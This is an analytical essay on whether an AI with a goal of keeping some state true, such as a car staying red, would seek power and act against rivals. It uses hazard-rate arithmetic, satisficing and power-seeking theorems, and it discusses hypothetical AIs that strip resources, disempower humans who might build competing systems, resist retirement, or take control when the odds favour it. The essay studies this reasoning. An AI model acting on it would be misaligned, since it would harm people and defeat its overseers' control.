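# Whether keeping a goal satisfied over time gives an agent reason to act against rivals

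## Goals met once, goals kept met, and the argument from defence

An agent may want to paint a car red, or it may want the car to stay red for ever. The first goal is met once the paint dries, and nothing that happens to the car afterwards changes that. The second goal can be spoiled at any later date by rust, theft or repainting, so the agent has something to lose for as long as the car exists. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how artificial systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, conclude from the second case that an AI with something to protect, however small and cheap, would have reason to gather power and to weaken anyone who could interfere. The underlying idea goes back at least to 1651, when Thomas Hobbes listed fear for one's own safety among the causes of conflict.

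### Achievement, maintenance and satiety

Computer scientists who specify the behaviour of software agents distinguish achievement goals, such as "paint the car red", from maintenance goals, such as "keep the car red". An achievement goal is complete once the agent has reached some state, while a maintenance goal requires some state to continue to hold, for a period or for ever. Temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for time, can express both. If p stands for "the car is red", then ◇p ("eventually p") means that p is true now or at some later moment, and □p ("always p") means that p is true now and at every later moment. A maintenance goal for a limited period can be written p U q ("p until q"), which means that q comes true at some point and p holds at every moment before that. An agent that has to keep the car red until its owner sells it has a goal of this form.

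"Always p" is equivalent to "not eventually not-p", so keeping the car red for ever is the same thing as never once letting it turn another colour. It follows that a finite stretch of history can settle the two goals only in opposite directions. One red afternoon completes the achievement goal for good, and no run of blue afternoons proves that it has failed, since the car may yet turn red. With the maintenance goal, one blue afternoon is a failure and no run of red afternoons amounts to success. (Strictly read, □p is then false for good, and an agent that cared only about its truth would have nothing left to defend. Most people who imagine such an agent probably have something more forgiving in mind, where every red day counts and the agent repaints the car and carries on.)

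*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), a paper on checking what programmed agents can bring about, models agents that drop an achievement goal as soon as it comes true. Its example of a maintenance goal is a Mars robot that must keep its fuel above a threshold. The paper distinguishes reactive maintenance goals, which lead the robot to refuel after the level has dropped too low, from proactive ones, which lead it to avoid situations in which the level would drop. An agent with a reactive goal to keep the car red would repaint it after each act of vandalism and otherwise do nothing. Only an agent with a proactive goal has reason to consider who might own blue paint next year. So having a goal that lasts over time doesn't by itself make an agent plan ahead. But an agent that plans to maximise the expected time the car stays red will be proactive, because an avoidable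 loss next year lowers its score as much as a loss today.

How long a goal lasts is separate from how many resources it takes to fulfil. A satiable goal can be fully or almost fully satisfied with limited resources, such as having one red car, but not having as many red cars as possible. A bounded agent has only satiable final goals (the things it wants for their own sake). An expansionist agent wants more resources or territory without limit, whatever its safety requires. Keeping one car red for ever takes very little paint per decade, but whether the goal is satiable also depends on the resources needed to protect the car.

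### Why small goals looked safe

Worries about powerful AI often start from instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means are useful for almost any end. Steve Omohundro proposed an early version in 2008. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form, on which many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same several things because attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that makes diamonds both need matter and energy, and both stop producing if someone switches them off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many or all of the usual candidates (survival, unaltered goals, resources, information) can be classed as forms of power. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry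 in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a sufficient condition for the extreme case, in which an agent uses every joule of energy it can get. The condition is that, for each plan open to the agent, a slightly better plan uses one joule more.

Researchers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's aims as a random draw from all possible rankings of outcomes, and finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent. He also proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, though the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The argument from defence avoids part of this difficulty because it starts from a known feature of the goal, that some state must last, and so does not need a claim about most goals.

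Satiable goals are the natural exception to instrumental convergence. An agent that can do all it wants with one kilowatt has no evident use for a second. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from the research group AI Impacts, mentions two kinds of agent that need not want control of everything: those whose goals are easily satiated, and those that care only about the near future. Arbital states a narrower exception. Its example is an agent designed to have little impact on the world, which can satisfy all its goals within bounded regions of space and time and with bounded effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* calls such goals "Tasks" and makes the time limit part of the definition. An agent that wants to keep a car red forever seems to fit AI Impacts' first kind, since looking after one car takes few resources, but its goal cannot be a Task because it has no time limit. The argument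 from defence concerns goals like this, which take few resources to satisfy but have no end date.

The answer has some practical importance because people have proposed relying on satiable goals. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends giving AI systems the things they turn out to want that take few resources to provide, so that they have less reason to work against their developers. One preference it mentions, not being retired from service, is a maintenance goal. Redwood intends the policy for AIs that cannot yet easily take control. It warns that the policy will not work indefinitely, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of seizing control even if their unintended wants took few resources to satisfy.

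### The argument from defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the exception in *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that some preferences satiate. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. They argue that an AI could have many preferences like that and still want everything, and one reason they give is defence. If the AI wished to defend a single thing "until the end of time", it would prefer to spend the universe's resources on gathering matter and building defences, since aliens might arrive from far away in millions of years and encroach on its space. The demand for resources comes from the length of time and the possibility that other agents exist, whatever the size of the thing being defended.

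On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a much closer rival. Even if humans plainly had no wish to compete with the AI, they write, it might still regard them as a source of threats, because they could build a second superintelligence that did compete. This is a pure security motive, a reason to gain power or weaken others that comes only from protecting what one already has. Other dangers on their list don't depend on this motive. They expect that an AI content with a few solar systems would probably still destroy humanity by using up the Earth on the way to the rest, much as people have ruined chimpanzee habitat for land and timber without any malice towards chimpanzees. That may be right, but it isn't evidence that having something to protect gives an agent reason to act against its rivals.

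The red car example comes from this page too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI devoted to nothing except painting a particular car red, and predict that it would find ways to spend extra energy on making sure the car was red and on defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. As worded, the example combines the goal of having painted the car red with the goal of keeping it red. The extra checking makes sense for either goal, but the defences make sense only if the AI wants the car to stay red. An AI that only wants to have painted the car has no reason to stop someone from painting it blue next year.

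Arbital has an earlier version without this ambiguity. Its agent wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible, which is a maintenance goal from the outset. According to the entry, such an agent would build fortresses around the button and store energy to sustain them and repair the button for as long as possible. The entry then applies its condition about joules: for any plan that gives the button a 0.999 chance of staying pressed, another gives it 0.9999 and uses up the mass-energy of one more star. An agent that ranks plans purely by that probability, and has nothing it would rather do with the star, will take it. Even an agent alone in the universe would want the repairs and energy stores, because things wear out. Only the fortress suggests an enemy, and the entry never mentions one.

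The supplement makes two other arguments besides the argument from defence, and support for one is easily mistaken for support for another. The first is that an agent with many goals is insatiable if even one of them is. For example, an agent with a satiable wish for oxygen and an insatiable wish to improve the world is insatiable overall. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, had made the point about AI training. He argued that if training produces a hundred different wants, each extra unit of energy probably helps satisfy at least one of them a little more, which is reason enough to enclose the Sun. This may well be the more likely route to trouble in practice. But such an agent would take the stars even in a universe where it had no rivals and nothing to fear, so its behaviour is not evidence about whether the wish to keep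 something safe is enough to make an agent expand.

The second neighbouring argument concerns certainty. Arbital illustrates it with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", which is ordered to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The task is limited in space and time, and the top score is easy to reach. But a careful reasoner never gives a factual claim a probability of exactly 1 (Cromwell's Rule), and the broomstick's cameras might be faulty. Each extra bucket makes success very slightly more probable, so the broomstick keeps pouring and eventually floods the workshop. Arbital's *Mild optimization* applies the same reasoning to an AI that has to paint one car pink. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing at least one pink car outranks a plan with a 0.999 chance, however many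 more resources it uses.

This doubt is about whether the agent has already succeeded, and it applies to achievement goals as much as maintenance goals. Better cameras would reduce it but would not help with the defence problem, because even a perfect view of the car today gives no assurance about the next century. In both arguments, though, the agent keeps trying to raise an already high probability of success, and both face the same objection, that an agent could accept any plan above some threshold, say 0.95, and stop there.

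### The argument in steps

Neither the supplement nor Arbital lays out the argument from defence as a series of premises. The following version continues through to action against others.

1. The agent has a final goal that some state should last for a long time or for ever, and the distant part of that time carries weight in its present choices.
2. Threats to the state persist. At every later moment there is some chance that nature or another agent will end it.
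3. More power lowers that chance, and goes on lowering it however much power the agent already has.
4. Acting against rivals protects the state better than the alternatives do, after the agent has counted the costs and risks of acting.
5. Nothing stops the process early. No other goal, no standard of "safe enough" and no rising cost halts the agent before its precautions do serious harm to others.

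If all five hold, an agent that wants only to keep what it has will still gain power at others' expense and act against those who might later threaten it.

Premise 1 excludes achievement goals only once they are met. An agent that has not yet painted its car can lose the chance to do so, so it has some reason to protect itself until it finishes. After that, its goal is no longer at risk. Premise 2 depends on the arithmetic of how small chances add up over long periods. The second half of premise 3 makes a much stronger claim than the first. If power helped only up to a point, the agent would have reason to build a fort but not to collect stars.

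Premise 4 has the least support in either text. Building fortresses or defences against aliens is different from attacking someone because of what they may do later. Arbital itself warns against inferring that an agent should do something merely because it would help. In its example, a $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but that is no reason to buy it when another seller asks $400. Similarly, even if removing a rival would make the button safer, the agent might do better to fortify, deter, bargain or keep out of sight. The timing of the threat also matters. Preemption, in the broad sense, is acting first against a threat, and in the strict sense it is acting first against an attack that one believes to be imminent. Prevention is acting now against a rival that is not about to attack but may become dangerous later. Acting against aliens who might arrive in millions of years,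 or against humans who might some day build a competing AI, would be prevention. In such cases the evidence of hostile intent is weakest and there is usually the most time to try something else.

Premise 5 depends partly on whether anyone could build an AI that reliably settles for less, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. It also depends on what else the agent values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to merge: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that money would serve many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Premises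 1 to 3 support only the first claim, and only for agents with something to maintain.

Thorstad's example is in tension with the supplement's remark that one unsatisfied goal among many is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares see each further goal as another chance for the agent to have one that is never satisfied, while Thorstad thinks further goals restrain the agent. Both can be right, depending on what the further goals are about. A fondness for diamonds does not restrain an agent that is guarding a red car, but concern for the people who own blue paint might, if it outweighs the small gain in safety from getting rid of them.

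## How the wish to keep a goal met becomes a demand for safety

An agent that wants its car to stay red runs some risk of failure every year. How much it should give up to reduce that risk depends mostly on how far its goal extends into the future. A tenfold improvement in safety is worth almost any sacrifice for some maintenance goals, and a sacrifice of about 2 per cent for others.

### How small risks add up

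The hazard rate h is the chance per unit of time that the agent loses the maintained state, given that the state has lasted so far. If h is constant, multiplying the chances of getting through each short interval gives a probability of exp(−hT) that the state survives to time T. The statistical review *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) gives the average duration in this case as 1/h. If the hazard rate for a car's redness is 0.001 per year, the car stays red for 1,000 years on average.

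A constant hazard is the only kind that is memoryless, as Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022). A car that has been red for 500 years has the same prospects as it had on the first day, so the danger never passes. The agent can also be highly confident only over short periods. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same model to AI systems working on long tasks, and calculates that the period with an 80 per cent chance of success is only about a third as long as the period with a 50 per cent chance. The car's chance of survival is 50 per cent over 693 years, 80 per cent over 223 years and 99 per cent over only ten years.

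Now suppose a precaution permanently cuts the hazard rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 a year. (These numbers are invented for illustration and assume a constant hazard before and after the precaution.) The chance of surviving 1,000 years rises from 37 to 90 per cent, and the average duration rises from 1,000 to 10,000 years. Over ten years, though, the chance of survival rises only from 99.0 to 99.9 per cent.

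Both rates have counterparts in the debate about human extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad's work on that subject, mentions the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year and Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.001 and 0.0001 equally credible should average the expected durations, 1,000 and 10,000 years, rather than the rates. The result is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.00018. This is much nearer the lower rate because most of the expected years lie in the safer possibility. An agent that doesn't know how dangerous its world is may therefore have more future to protect than its average estimate of the danger suggests.

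### Four versions of the goal

"Keep the car red" can mean at least four things, and the same tenfold cut in risk has a very different value under each.

| Goal | Value at hazard rate h | h = 0.001 | h = 0.0001 | Motive for the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for 10 years | exp(−10h) | 99.0% | 99.9% | Negligible |
| Hold for 1,000 years | exp(−1000h) | 37% | 90% | Strong |
| Hold as long as possible | 1/h | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Strong |
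| Hold for ever, or it counts for nothing | 0 for any constant h above 0 | 0 | 0 | None, unless the hazard can keep falling |
| Hold with a 5% yearly discount | v/(0.05 + h) | 19.6v | 20.0v | Negligible |

With a fixed end date, the motive first grows as the date moves further away, peaks at about 2,600 years in this example, and then shrinks. If the date is 100,000 years away, the car is almost certain to be lost at either hazard rate, and only a far larger cut in the rate would help. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) makes this point about humanity, which would need a risk of extinction below about two in a million per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. So a distant deadline gives an agent a strong motive only if the agent can make the hazard rate very low.

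An agent that wants the car to stay red as long as possible has no such peak. Cutting the hazard from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds 9,000 expected years, and the next tenfold cut adds 90,000. Arbital's button-guarding agent seems to have a goal of this kind. (For some beliefs about an unknown hazard rate the expected duration is infinite, as a theorem by Schultheis and colleagues implies, and then it can't rank the agent's options at all.)

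The value of a precaution also depends on how long it lasts. *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of preventing human extinction, uses a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk. Removing all risk for one century is worth exactly one extra century, however dangerous the world is. Reducing the risk in every century by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) times v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the original risk. For the car, a perfect fence that falls down after 100 years adds 100 years to an expected 1,000, while a permanent 90 per cent cut in risk adds 9,000. An agent with this goal therefore has reason to look for precautions that last, or that it can keep renewing. Getting rid of a rival for good might be one, provided that no other rival takes its place.

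The third version, in which the car must stay red for ever or else all is lost, can produce no motive at all, even though it sounds the most demanding. Under any constant hazard, the probability of lasting for ever is zero, and cutting the hazard tenfold leaves it at zero. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that for this probability to be above zero, the yearly chance of survival has to keep rising towards 1, fast enough that the total risk over all future time is finite. If the car's hazard started at 0.001 and fell by 1 per cent every year, the total risk over all future time would equal that of 100 years at the starting rate, and the car would have a 90 per cent chance of staying red for ever.

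An agent can reduce the hazard by making copies. Eubanks imagines storing data on hard drives that each have a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the owner adds one drive a year and replaces the broken ones, the data have a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Copying cannot preserve an original oil painting, or presumably one particular car. The drives must also fail independently. Any fixed yearly chance of losing every copy at once, for example to a giant comet, reduces the chance of lasting for ever to zero. An agent that needs its goal to stay met for ever must therefore eliminate every constant source of total loss or give up. If it sees even a slight prospect of eliminating them all, it has an extreme motive to try, since nothing less has any value to it.

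The last version adds discounting. Suppose each year with a red car is worth v, and the agent discounts later years at a rate ρ. A year at time t then contributes v × exp(−ρt) × exp(−ht), where the first exponential accounts for the delay and the second is the chance that the car is still red. Summing over all future time gives v/(ρ + h). At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, cutting h from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this total from 19.6v to just under 20v, a gain of about 1.8 per cent. Even perfect safety would add only 2 per cent. Such an agent might buy a better lock, but it would gain from a war only if its losses in the war were very small.

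The benefit of cutting the hazard depends on how large the hazard is relative to the discount rate. If the agent discounted at 0.01 per cent a year instead, the same cut would multiply the value of the car more than fivefold. Discounting doesn't always simply weaken the case for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a trade-off between faster growth and a higher risk of extinction, in which impatience reduces the weight of both later growth and later risk. But the owner of a red car isn't waiting for anything better, so for this agent discounting only reduces the reason to invest in safety.

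### Dangers that nobody can remove

The discount rate ρ and the hazard rate h affect v/(ρ + h) in the same way. Schultheis and colleagues point out that one can read a discount rate as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the reward becomes unavailable. An agent that discounts at 5 per cent a year therefore plans as if it faced a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing everything and could do nothing to change it. Likewise, a real danger that an agent cannot remove makes it behave as if it were impatient.

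Suppose a rival adds a hazard of 0.001 a year to the natural hazard the car already faces, which nothing can reduce. The benefit of removing the rival depends on the size of the natural hazard. If the natural hazard is also 0.001 a year, removing the rival raises the car's chance of surviving 1,000 years from 14 to 37 per cent and doubles its expected duration from 500 to 1,000 years. If there is no natural hazard, removing the rival raises the chance from 37 to 100 per cent and makes the expected duration infinite rather than 1,000 years. If the natural hazard is 0.01 a year, removing the rival raises the expected duration only from 91 to 100 years.

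Thorstad uses the cost of a biosecurity programme to show how large this effect can be. He starts from an earlier estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent of its level. On one of the estimate's models, the programme cost between $18 and $50 for each year of human life it was expected to save. Thorstad then adds the risk of extinction from other causes. If the total risk is 1 per cent per century, the cost per year of life is about the same as before. If it is 20 per cent, the cost is between $7,100 and $20,000. The cost rises about 400 times when the total risk is 20 times as high, because the benefit of a small cut falls with the square of the total risk.

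This weakens the argument from defence when an agent faces large dangers it can't remove. But if an agent can remove its dangers one after another, it gains more from each removal than from the one before. If three separate threats each add 0.001 to the yearly risk, removing the first adds 167 expected years, removing the second adds 500, and removing the third makes the expected time unlimited. So if the agent wants the car red for as long as possible, its motive to remove threats gets stronger as it gets safer. This doesn't happen to an agent with a fairly high discount rate, because the discount rate works like a threat that never goes away. In practice, an agent may not get down to its last threat, because taking over more of the world can provoke new ones.

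### Why a ceiling on utility does not cap spending

An agent that has nearly everything it wants may still have reason to act. Suppose it scores 1 if the car is red at a fixed date and 0 if not. Its utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible on average, can then never exceed 1. If the car already has a 99.9 per cent chance of being red on that date, the agent can raise its average score by only 0.001. Arbital's broomstick kept pouring for tiny gains like this, and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, has argued that a ceiling on utility gives little protection if taking over the universe has no drawback by the agent's own standards.

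Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a more general version of this in 2015, and *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) restates it. Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent can put resources into each region and take them out, and it tries to maximise its total utility over a finite number of steps. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and stripping that region would let it gain any utility elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes something from the region. The gain can be arbitrarily small, so the theorem covers an agent that strips a planet to make its car a millionth of a per cent safer.

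But a ceiling on utility can restrain an agent that does care about the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem guarantees that such an agent will take resources only if the gain elsewhere exceeds c, the most that anything happening in the region could matter to it. An agent whose car is already 99.9 per cent safe can gain at most 0.001. If it would lose more than that by stripping the planet of things it cares about, it will leave the planet alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who expects a machine indifferent to humans to leave them alone must argue that the machine would lose more than it gained by taking their resources. Thorstad lists bounded utility among the devices that could make such trade-offs less attractive. He and Armstrong don't really conflict here, since a bound can do a great deal to restrain an agent, but only if the agent would lose something by taking the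 resources.

Risk can deter an agent from taking more resources to protect its goal. Suppose seizing a star would raise the car's chance of surviving from 0.999 to 0.9999, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fight that destroys the car. The agent will decline, because the plan lowers the car's overall chance to about 0.9989. An agent that wanted as many red cars as possible might accept far worse odds for a large enough prize. But the first agent declines only because its car is already safe. If the car had only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and a successful gamble would raise that to 90 per cent, the agent would accept up to a 59 per cent risk of losing the car immediately. An agent with a bounded goal is therefore dangerous when its goal is insecure, or when its goal is secure but it can take what it likes without risk or other losses. A rule that lets the agent stop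 at "safe enough" would help in the second case, if the agent can be made to keep following it.

### What the theorems about power prove

The arithmetic so far did not need a general theory of power, and the general theories add less than one might expect. The best-known results come from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who study agents that collect rewards for being in different states. They prove that states from which an agent can reach more options are at least as good as states with fewer, under most ways of reassigning the same rewards among the states. Such models usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so most reassignments favor avoiding it.

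This result fits a maintenance goal badly, because an agent that has reached the state it wants may have no use for options. Thorstad gives an example in which shutdown has a reward of 3 and no other state has more than 2, so the agent goes to shutdown and stays there. An agent whose most valued state was "the car is red" would do the same if nothing could move it out of that state. It acquires a security motive only when the model includes a chance of losing the state, and counting options does not measure that chance.

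Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how the model is drawn. If we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent cannot leave, the theorem's reasoning implies that most agents would choose to enter the network and count sheep for ever. If a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, then the number of states is not good evidence of what it would do.

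Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, so that the future counts almost as much as the present, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The condition makes sense, since v/(ρ + h) is most sensitive to the hazard h when the discount rate ρ is small. But Thorstad finds no extended argument for the claim that this would come at others' expense. He adds that wanting to keep options open needn't favour disempowering people, citing Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering them could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

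Tarsney's framework is more useful here, though it also has no hazard rates. He measures power by the range of probabilities over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and shows that agents with different goals want different kinds of power. An "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes nearly ideal, mainly wants power to rule out the few bad ones. A "hard to please" agent wants power to make a few very good outcomes more likely. In one of his examples, the agent can either eliminate one outcome of its choice or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If only one of ten possible outcomes is bad, eliminating it gives an expected score of 1, while making a good one more likely gives about 0.92. If only one is good, eliminating a bad one gives 0.11, while making the good one more likely gives 0.25. An agent with a red car and a quiet life is easy to please, so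 it wants power mainly to protect what it has.

Tarsney also finds that near-absolute power will tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects are already very good without it or the costs of seeking it are high. Many maintenance agents already have very good prospects, at least if their goal has a ceiling and their hazard is low. Tarsney deliberately leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza together, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so they can all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can have the power to get the pizza they want only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Someone who wants their car to stay red has this kind of conflict only with someone who would paint it blue.

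## Whether an agent can settle for safe enough

Suppose an agent stops taking precautions once its car has a 95 per cent chance of staying red for the next century. If the risk of the car changing colour is constant, it must be no higher than about 0.05 per cent a year. An agent that starts with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which gives the car a 90 per cent chance, has to halve that risk. Keeping the car in a good garage may be enough, and the agent would then have no further reason to take precautions against people who own blue paint.

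Over long periods this is a lenient standard. An agent that renews it every century and only just meets it each time accepts a 60 per cent chance that the car will last 1,000 years. But the standard helps only if the agent can reach it. If rust and weather alone put the hazard at 0.001, no action against rivals will bring the chance up to 95 per cent. An agent that falls back on the best plan available will then behave like one with no threshold.

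### A threshold is different from a ceiling

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, without looking for the best. Let P(a) be the probability that the car stays red for the century if the agent follows plan a. Here, the satisficer accepts any plan with P(a) ≥ 0.95. A maximiser with a ceiling on its utility still picks the plan with the highest P(a), even if the last gain in safety uses up a star. The satisficer may choose that plan or one with P(a) = 0.96 that uses far fewer resources.

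Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, uses paperclips to illustrate the difference between a satisficer and a maximiser. His satisficer aims for an expected nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. A maximiser whose utility stops rising at nine would keep counting them obsessively. A commenter on the post noticed that this satisficer would also accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. An agent guarding a car can't make the same mistake if its target is a probability, but it can if its target is an expected duration. One chance in a million of keeping the car red for a billion years gives an expected 1,000 years, even though the plan almost certainly fails.

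It also matters whether the threshold applies to the agent's plans or to its running confidence. A reply under Armstrong's post describes how an agent that must never let its confidence fall below 95 per cent can easily comply by blinding itself or switching itself off, so that it receives no evidence that would lower it. A threshold for plans avoids this, because blinding itself does not help keep the car red.

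### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Armstrong argues that satisficing is unlikely to last in an agent that can rewrite itself. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so in general

E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U).

If the satisficer has a strategy that would meet its target, it could also turn itself into a maximiser and leave the strategy to the maximiser. Rewriting itself is easier when the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concludes that, unless very well-designed rules prevent such rewriting, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

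He allows an exception for cases in which other agents penalise maximisers. This matters for the argument from defence, because an agent's rivals may be watching it. Suppose a satisficer that rewrote itself as a maximiser would keep the car red with probability 0.999 if nobody noticed the change, but there is one chance in ten that rivals notice and destroy the car. The overall probability is about 0.90, so a satisficer with a 95 per cent threshold has to reject the rewrite.

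Even where the inequality holds, it shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable, not that the agent has a reason to become one. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls a satisficer reflectively consistent, because it approves of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of building a maximiser. If the car already has a 97 per cent chance, the threshold gives the agent no reason to become a maximiser.

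An example from the discussion under Armstrong's post does give a satisficer a reason to change itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, faces a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. She would take the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would wait for the ten and so expects nine. Sally could therefore meet her target by becoming a maximiser, but raising her target to ten would work just as well. She could also keep her design and commit before the toss to turning down the nine.

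The other possible reason is that rewriting is, in Armstrong's word, "easier". A threshold does not favour easy plans over hard ones, so the agent needs a further rule for choosing among the plans that pass. Several commenters pointed out that a satisficer isn't fully defined without one. If the rule is to do as little work as possible, the agent will choose rewriting whenever it is less work. If the rule is to use as few resources as possible, including those used by anything the agent builds, a maximiser that goes after stars is about the worst choice.

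Choosing at random is risky too, because the risk adds up over repeated choices. Suppose that every year the agent picks a new plan at random from those that pass, and one in a hundred of them involves becoming a maximiser. The chance that it is still a satisficer after a century is 37 per cent. Once it becomes a maximiser, it won't change back, since a maximiser would normally approve only of successors that maximise the same thing.

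### The case against robust laziness

Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on agents that dislike effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that a person who hates doing more work than necessary has a good reason to create a much harder-working servant to do all of it from then on, given a reasonable chance of success. Someone who doesn't mind work, and stops when the job is done, might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same supplement, states that "[s]atisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." It argues that a lazy AI would have no qualms about building a diligent one, or about curing its own laziness if it found a lazy enough way.

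The argument that an agent settling for safe enough might still unleash a maximiser works if the agent counts only its own effort, but not if it also counts its servant's effort and damage as its own. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, Pihlakas holds the main agent responsible for whatever its sub-agents do. He also argues that an agent with several instrumental aims would waste resources by putting too much into any one of them, such as building walls. Armstrong's discussion gives less hope that such a rule can be written, and one reply says a ban on unleashing a maximiser "or something similar" would be very tricky to code.

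Yudkowsky and Soares also ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would have a friendly genie wipe out malaria. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* they add that most lazy people have no easy way to get a great deal done, and might well use one if they had it. That is plausible, but it shows that people have other wants, which is the argument from many goals again. An agent that cares only about a 95 per cent chance for its car has no other wants.

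The remaining steps are predictions, and Yudkowsky and Soares mostly present them that way. They predict that even a large international effort to penalise an AI for overdoing its tasks would produce something like a "surface patch". They doubt that gradient descent, which adjusts a network during training, would reliably find a deeper fix that would last as the AI reflected, modified itself and became able to cure cancer. Their main reason is that pushing the world in some direction seems a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and building nothing else that pushes harder. They describe this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but offer no proof or experiment for it. A thermostat is weak evidence against them because, although it stops at the right temperature with very little machinery, it doesn't plan or build other thermostats.

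Their expectation that companies won't try very hard has some precedent. They write that some AIs have acted a bit lazy and that the laboratories retrained them to push harder. Someone who pays for an AI to finish a difficult job usually doesn't want it to stop early, and it may be hard to train persistence at useful work without training persistence in general.

### Goals that leave nothing to guard

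Some goals avoid the security motive because they concern only the agent's own conduct. An agent whose goal is "I do not repaint the car", rather than "the car is not repainted", still satisfies it if a vandal repaints the car, so it has no reason to guard the car or weaken the vandal. It can also comply perfectly by doing nothing, which takes no power.

The rule has to be worded carefully, though, because an agent that maximises its chance of never repainting the car has a maintenance goal again, this time about its own future behaviour. Somebody might trick it or reprogram it, and it would have reason to stop them. That motive goes away only if the rule applies to each choice separately, so that the agent refuses to repaint the car now even if repainting it once today would prevent the agent from repainting it five times next year. The rule also has to cover delegation, or the agent could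 build a robot to do the painting. Refraining from repainting the car doesn't keep it red, so someone who wants it protected has to give the agent a goal about the car as well. The rule then limits what the agent may do to protect the car, but doesn't remove the motive to stop people who threaten it.

An end date limits which threats matter. If the car has to stay red only until the end of next year, the agent can ignore a rival that needs 50 years to become dangerous. Until that date, though, a maximiser still gains from any increase in safety, however small. A calendar date is also a better end point than an event the agent can influence. An agent that must keep the car red until its owner sells it could meet its goal by pressing the owner to sell immediately.

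A designer could instead make the agent indifferent to losses that others cause. It would still fight rust, but a repainting by someone else would not lower its score. The difficulty is choosing what score to give for a repainting. Suppose the car has to last 1,000 years, and rust alone leaves it a 37 per cent chance. If a repainting counts as full success, the agent does best to leave the garage open so that vandals can get in. If it counts as 0.37, the score the agent could have expected anyway, the agent has no reason to prevent vandalism or to invite it, so it would not threaten anyone over the car but would not guard it from vandals either.

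### Satisfying cheap preferences

Developers may not get to choose what an AI wants. Redwood proposes finding out which unintended wants are easy to satisfy, and satisfying them. Its main example is an AI that wants high rewards for its tasks. Unless they caught it undermining their control, developers would give it the full reward after every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. Suppose the AI wouldn't give up a guaranteed full reward for anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of no reward. In theory, it will then try to take control only if it thinks its chance of success is more than 0.99 times the chance that the developers will keep their promise.

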